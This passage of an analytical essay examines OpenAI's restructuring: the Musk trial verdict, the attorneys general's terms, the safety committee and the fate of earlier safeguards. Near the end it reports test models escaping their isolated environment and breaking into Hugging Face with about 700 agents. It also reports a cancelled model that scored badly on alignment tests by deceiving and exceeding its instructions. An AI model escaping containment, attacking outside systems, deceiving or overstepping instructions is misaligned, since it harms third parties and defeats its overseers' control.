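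Musk dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial began on 27 April, which left two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). He was asking for as much as $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman's removal from the board. The two sides had agreed to try liability first and remedies later, with an advisory jury for the liability phase, according to *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026). An advisory jury gives the judge its view of the facts, but she makes the decision.

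Reports from the trial usually put Musk's contribution at $38 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives that figure and calls the money an investment, while Local News Matters used it for the gifts that had allegedly created the trust. Neither outlet explained why the figure differed from the "$44+ million" in the March 2025 order. The discrepancy did not affect the result, which depended on dates.

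On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the case in August 2024, so the three-year limit reached back to August 2021. By then OpenAI had been running a for-profit company for about two years and had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk put more weight on later events, such as Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had led OpenAI to remove the profit cap.

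Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the jury's findings, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for them, Gold and Delouya reported for CNN. She told the courtroom that she had always said she would accept the verdict, according to Michigan Public (2026). But Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that a written ruling was still to come.

As The Decoder (2026) pointed out, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Both sides exaggerated the verdict. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, for example, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts".

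Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but the jurors had to weigh three weeks of evidence about what he knew and when, and they did not accept his account. The time limit is also reasonable, because someone who thinks a charity has misused his money should say so before other people spend years and billions of dollars building on the arrangement.

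The verdict has very little bearing on Encode's objection. The jury decided only the question of timing, and nobody could have accused Encode of waiting too long, since it went to court within about a day of OpenAI publishing its plan. The trial produced no finding on whether a charity may give up control of a company that is trying to build AGI.

### The remaining claims and the appeal

Musk's antitrust claims remained after the verdict. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that the testimony about fierce competition in AI would make the claims harder to prove. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider them. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that they would make much progress, given the judge's scepticism.

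Musk also said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, on the grounds that the decision set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The antitrust claims could delay an appeal, because a party can normally appeal only after the court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. The appeal judges would first have to decide whether Musk sued in time. Even if he won on that, he would probably need a new trial before any court decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

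## How OpenAI's plan changed and which safeguards survived

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024, more than two months before Encode filed its brief. She could step in without emails like Musk's because she represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gets his authority from a state law on the supervision of charities. That law also covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General (2025) noted in a later agreement with OpenAI.

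Bonta could also let others sue in the state's name by granting them relator status. His department denied Musk's request for that status in April 2025.

The attorneys general had another advantage over Musk because OpenAI wanted them to confirm that they would not object to its plan, which let them bargain over the terms. In Musk's case, by contrast, Gonzalez Rogers was deciding whether to halt the plan. Jennings filed her own brief in that case, but she got her results by negotiating with OpenAI.

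### The April 2025 open letter

Encode and its allies made their case to the attorneys general in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), dated 17 April 2025. The signatories included Hinton, Russell, Calvin, Gandhi, Encode's lawyer Tyler Whitmer, and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

The signatories repeated the brief's arguments about directors' duties, the stop-and-assist clause and the price of control. Their list of six safeguards omitted the power to cancel all equity and instead included the profit cap, a board with an independent majority, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it.

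They also made the enforcement argument missing from the brief, adding that the shareholders who would replace elected officials as enforcers would usually have a financial interest in profit.

The letter also made a better argument about money than the brief did. OpenAI had promised to create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, but the signatories pointed out that the nonprofit would receive its new shares in exchange for the economic interest it already had. As OpenAI described the deal, the nonprofit might have been paid nothing for giving up control. This objection is more useful to a regulator than the claim that control is priceless, because the regulator can check it against the terms of the deal.

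Encode's brief had ignored the risk that a less careful company would overtake OpenAI. The letter addressed this by listing reasons to doubt that OpenAI was more careful than its rivals, including reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power. The signatories wrote that if the worry was China, OpenAI could lend its staff and computers to another American company. This is consistent with the Charter, though it is hard to imagine any OpenAI board doing it.

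### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. It kept the rest of the December plan, under which the for-profit would become a PBC and ordinary stock would replace the capped-profit structure. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, credited the change to "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general. He did not mention Musk, the court or Encode. Jennings's office likewise said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta.

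Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This explanation is a little too convenient, because if competition will keep any single company from making enormous profits, the cap would rarely have applied and investors would have had little to gain from removing it, though some may simply have wanted shares that were easier to understand.

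OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan to Bonta on 15 May, in reply to a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) described how the nonprofit would control the PBC. The nonprofit alone could appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The lawyers compared the arrangement to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

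They also wrote that OpenAI's charitable assets "consist principally of its equity interests" in the for-profit, but Encode had argued that control was the most important asset. OpenAI could now reply that the nonprofit was not giving up control.

Whether that was true depended on what control meant. Calvin, Whitmer and three others had already written to the attorneys general about this on 12 May. Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), explained that the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the existing company, so it could make the company's decisions itself as well as choose its directors. A controlling shareholder usually can only elect the directors, who run the business.

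Those directors would also have a different duty, which is to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired a PBC board for putting profit first, the new directors would have the same legal duty and might feel obliged to make the same choice. Appointing directors would therefore not be enough unless OpenAI also changed their legal duty. The critics asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and got part of what they asked for.

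### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the day Jennings issued a statement of no objection and a day after Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices and was better for it.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

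The nonprofit controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors regardless of those percentages. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", but 74% is the share of the company that others own.

The nonprofit can also remove directors, but it does not have sole power to do so. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the PBC's certificate also lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. With the October shareholdings, reaching that threshold without the nonprofit's votes would take about 90% of the other shares and require Microsoft's support. This weakens the nonprofit's control only slightly, but the effect will grow if new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

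The most important condition is that, on "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is in the certificate, and it exempts the decisions Encode cared about most from the directors' ordinary balancing duty. OpenAI's May letter contained no similar rule.

The rule is narrower than the duty it replaced, which required directors to put the mission first in every decision. Directors can now balance the mission against profit when they set prices, lobby legislators or decide how fast to expand. Brundage had worried about this kind of everyday decision in December 2024.

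The rule also has a gap, because it specifies what directors must ignore but doesn't require them to be cautious. A director who sincerely thinks a quick release serves the mission could still vote for it.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is meant to catch such cases. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California's memorandum also provides for the committee to have an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, which the nonprofit and the PBC were to set out in a contract. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, though he can attend all of the PBC's board meetings as an observer.

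The attorneys general kept several rights for themselves:

- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review the change and send the nonprofit the bill.
- Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
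- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- A San Francisco court will settle disputes over California's memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may decide to give them up. The directors would still owe their duty to the mission when making that decision, and Bonta would probably get his 21 days' notice. But the notice would not give him the power to block the decision, so he might have to go to court to stop it.

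### What became of the four safeguards

Encode's brief named four things the public stood to lose. The table compares them under the old structure, the plan Encode opposed and the structure OpenAI adopted.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to the mission | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Directors balance the mission against other interests | Mission alone on safety and security, balancing on everything else |
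| Nonprofit control | Nonprofit manages the company through an entity it owns | Nonprofit holds shares but has no special powers | Nonprofit appoints all directors, can remove them, and can halt releases through its safety committee |
| Stop-and-assist clause | In the Charter, whose principles the operating agreement ranked above profit | Not mentioned | Still in the Charter, which the PBC must publish, but not in its certificate |
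| Cancelling all equity | The board could do it for safety, according to Altman | Almost certainly lost, since investors would get ordinary shares | Probably lost, since everyone now holds ordinary shares |

The Charter's stop-and-assist clause survived in a weaker form. Not For Private Gain counts it as kept, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the new company only has to publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain concedes that the clause would have to be in the certificate to legally bind the PBC.

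The power to cancel equity seems to have disappeared without anyone trying to keep it. Neither California's memorandum nor Jennings's list of commitments mentions it, and OpenAI now describes all its shares as traditional stock. Losing this power may not matter much, given how hard it would have been to use.

A more important safeguard was the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded those technologies. Both protections are gone, according to Not For Private Gain. Encode had asked in its brief who would get the AGI if OpenAI abandoned its old structure. The PBC now would, and the nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors and oversees safety.

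### How critics and defenders judged the result

Encode had a mixed view of the outcome. Calvin and Whitmer signed Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, which calls it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and thought the safety committee's approval rights were the most important.

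Its main concern was the people who would use these powers. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit board's power over the PBC's directors was largely power over its own members. To address this, the attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties, and the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps deliver that training. They also required a second director to leave the PBC's board within a year, which would still leave most of the nonprofit's directors on both boards.

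The warrant may also give the nonprofit the wrong incentive. It pays out only if the company's shares rise more than tenfold, which, according to the same statement, gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed. Encode had objected to investors having this incentive, which the nonprofit supervising the company now shares.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like an attempt to do so, though its failure supports his broader point. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with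 a hasty deal. But their review had lasted more than a year.

Politicians in Delaware were happier. Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for leaving a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her description of the rules is fair, but it was too early to know how OpenAI would apply them.

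### What has changed in 2026

The Charter, including its stop-and-assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but OpenAI had given little sign of how it would apply the clause. That month, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of OpenAI's compliance, which Encode's Calvin and Brian McGrail co-signed.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has attracted more attention. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed it six times in nine filings, and that the 2025 form dropped the last reference to safety. The legal effect is probably small, because the attorneys general tied both companies to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot change. Jennings also described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which may help counter any later argument that it no longer covers safety.

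OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be listed in 2027 or sooner. Creating new shares that can vote on directors would generally need the nonprofit's written approval, so a listing should not automatically end the nonprofit's control. But the nonprofit could agree to weaker rights, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will both survive. The nonprofit's stake may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March.

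The best evidence that the safety committee has any effect came from Musk's trial. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This counts against Weissman's view that control is an illusion, although the public does not know which models Kolter meant or how long the delays lasted.

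Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". As of September, the nonprofit had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to support the committee, whose members are part-time directors. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

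That same month OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

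Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The evidence for that is thin, because the rule covers only what directors may consider, and carelessness about a test does not show that they were thinking about shareholders. The incident is more troubling for the safety committee, whose clearest power is to halt releases, because these models did their damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, but nobody outside the company knows whether it heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

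In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the cancellation as the company's own choice, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it "seemingly unilateral".

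It is unclear whether Kolter's committee played any part. It may not have needed to act if OpenAI's managers stopped the release themselves. The decision is consistent with the mission-only rule, but a company about to sell shares to the public also has commercial reasons not to release a deceptive model. The new structure would face a harder test if OpenAI's managers wanted to release a model and the committee did not.
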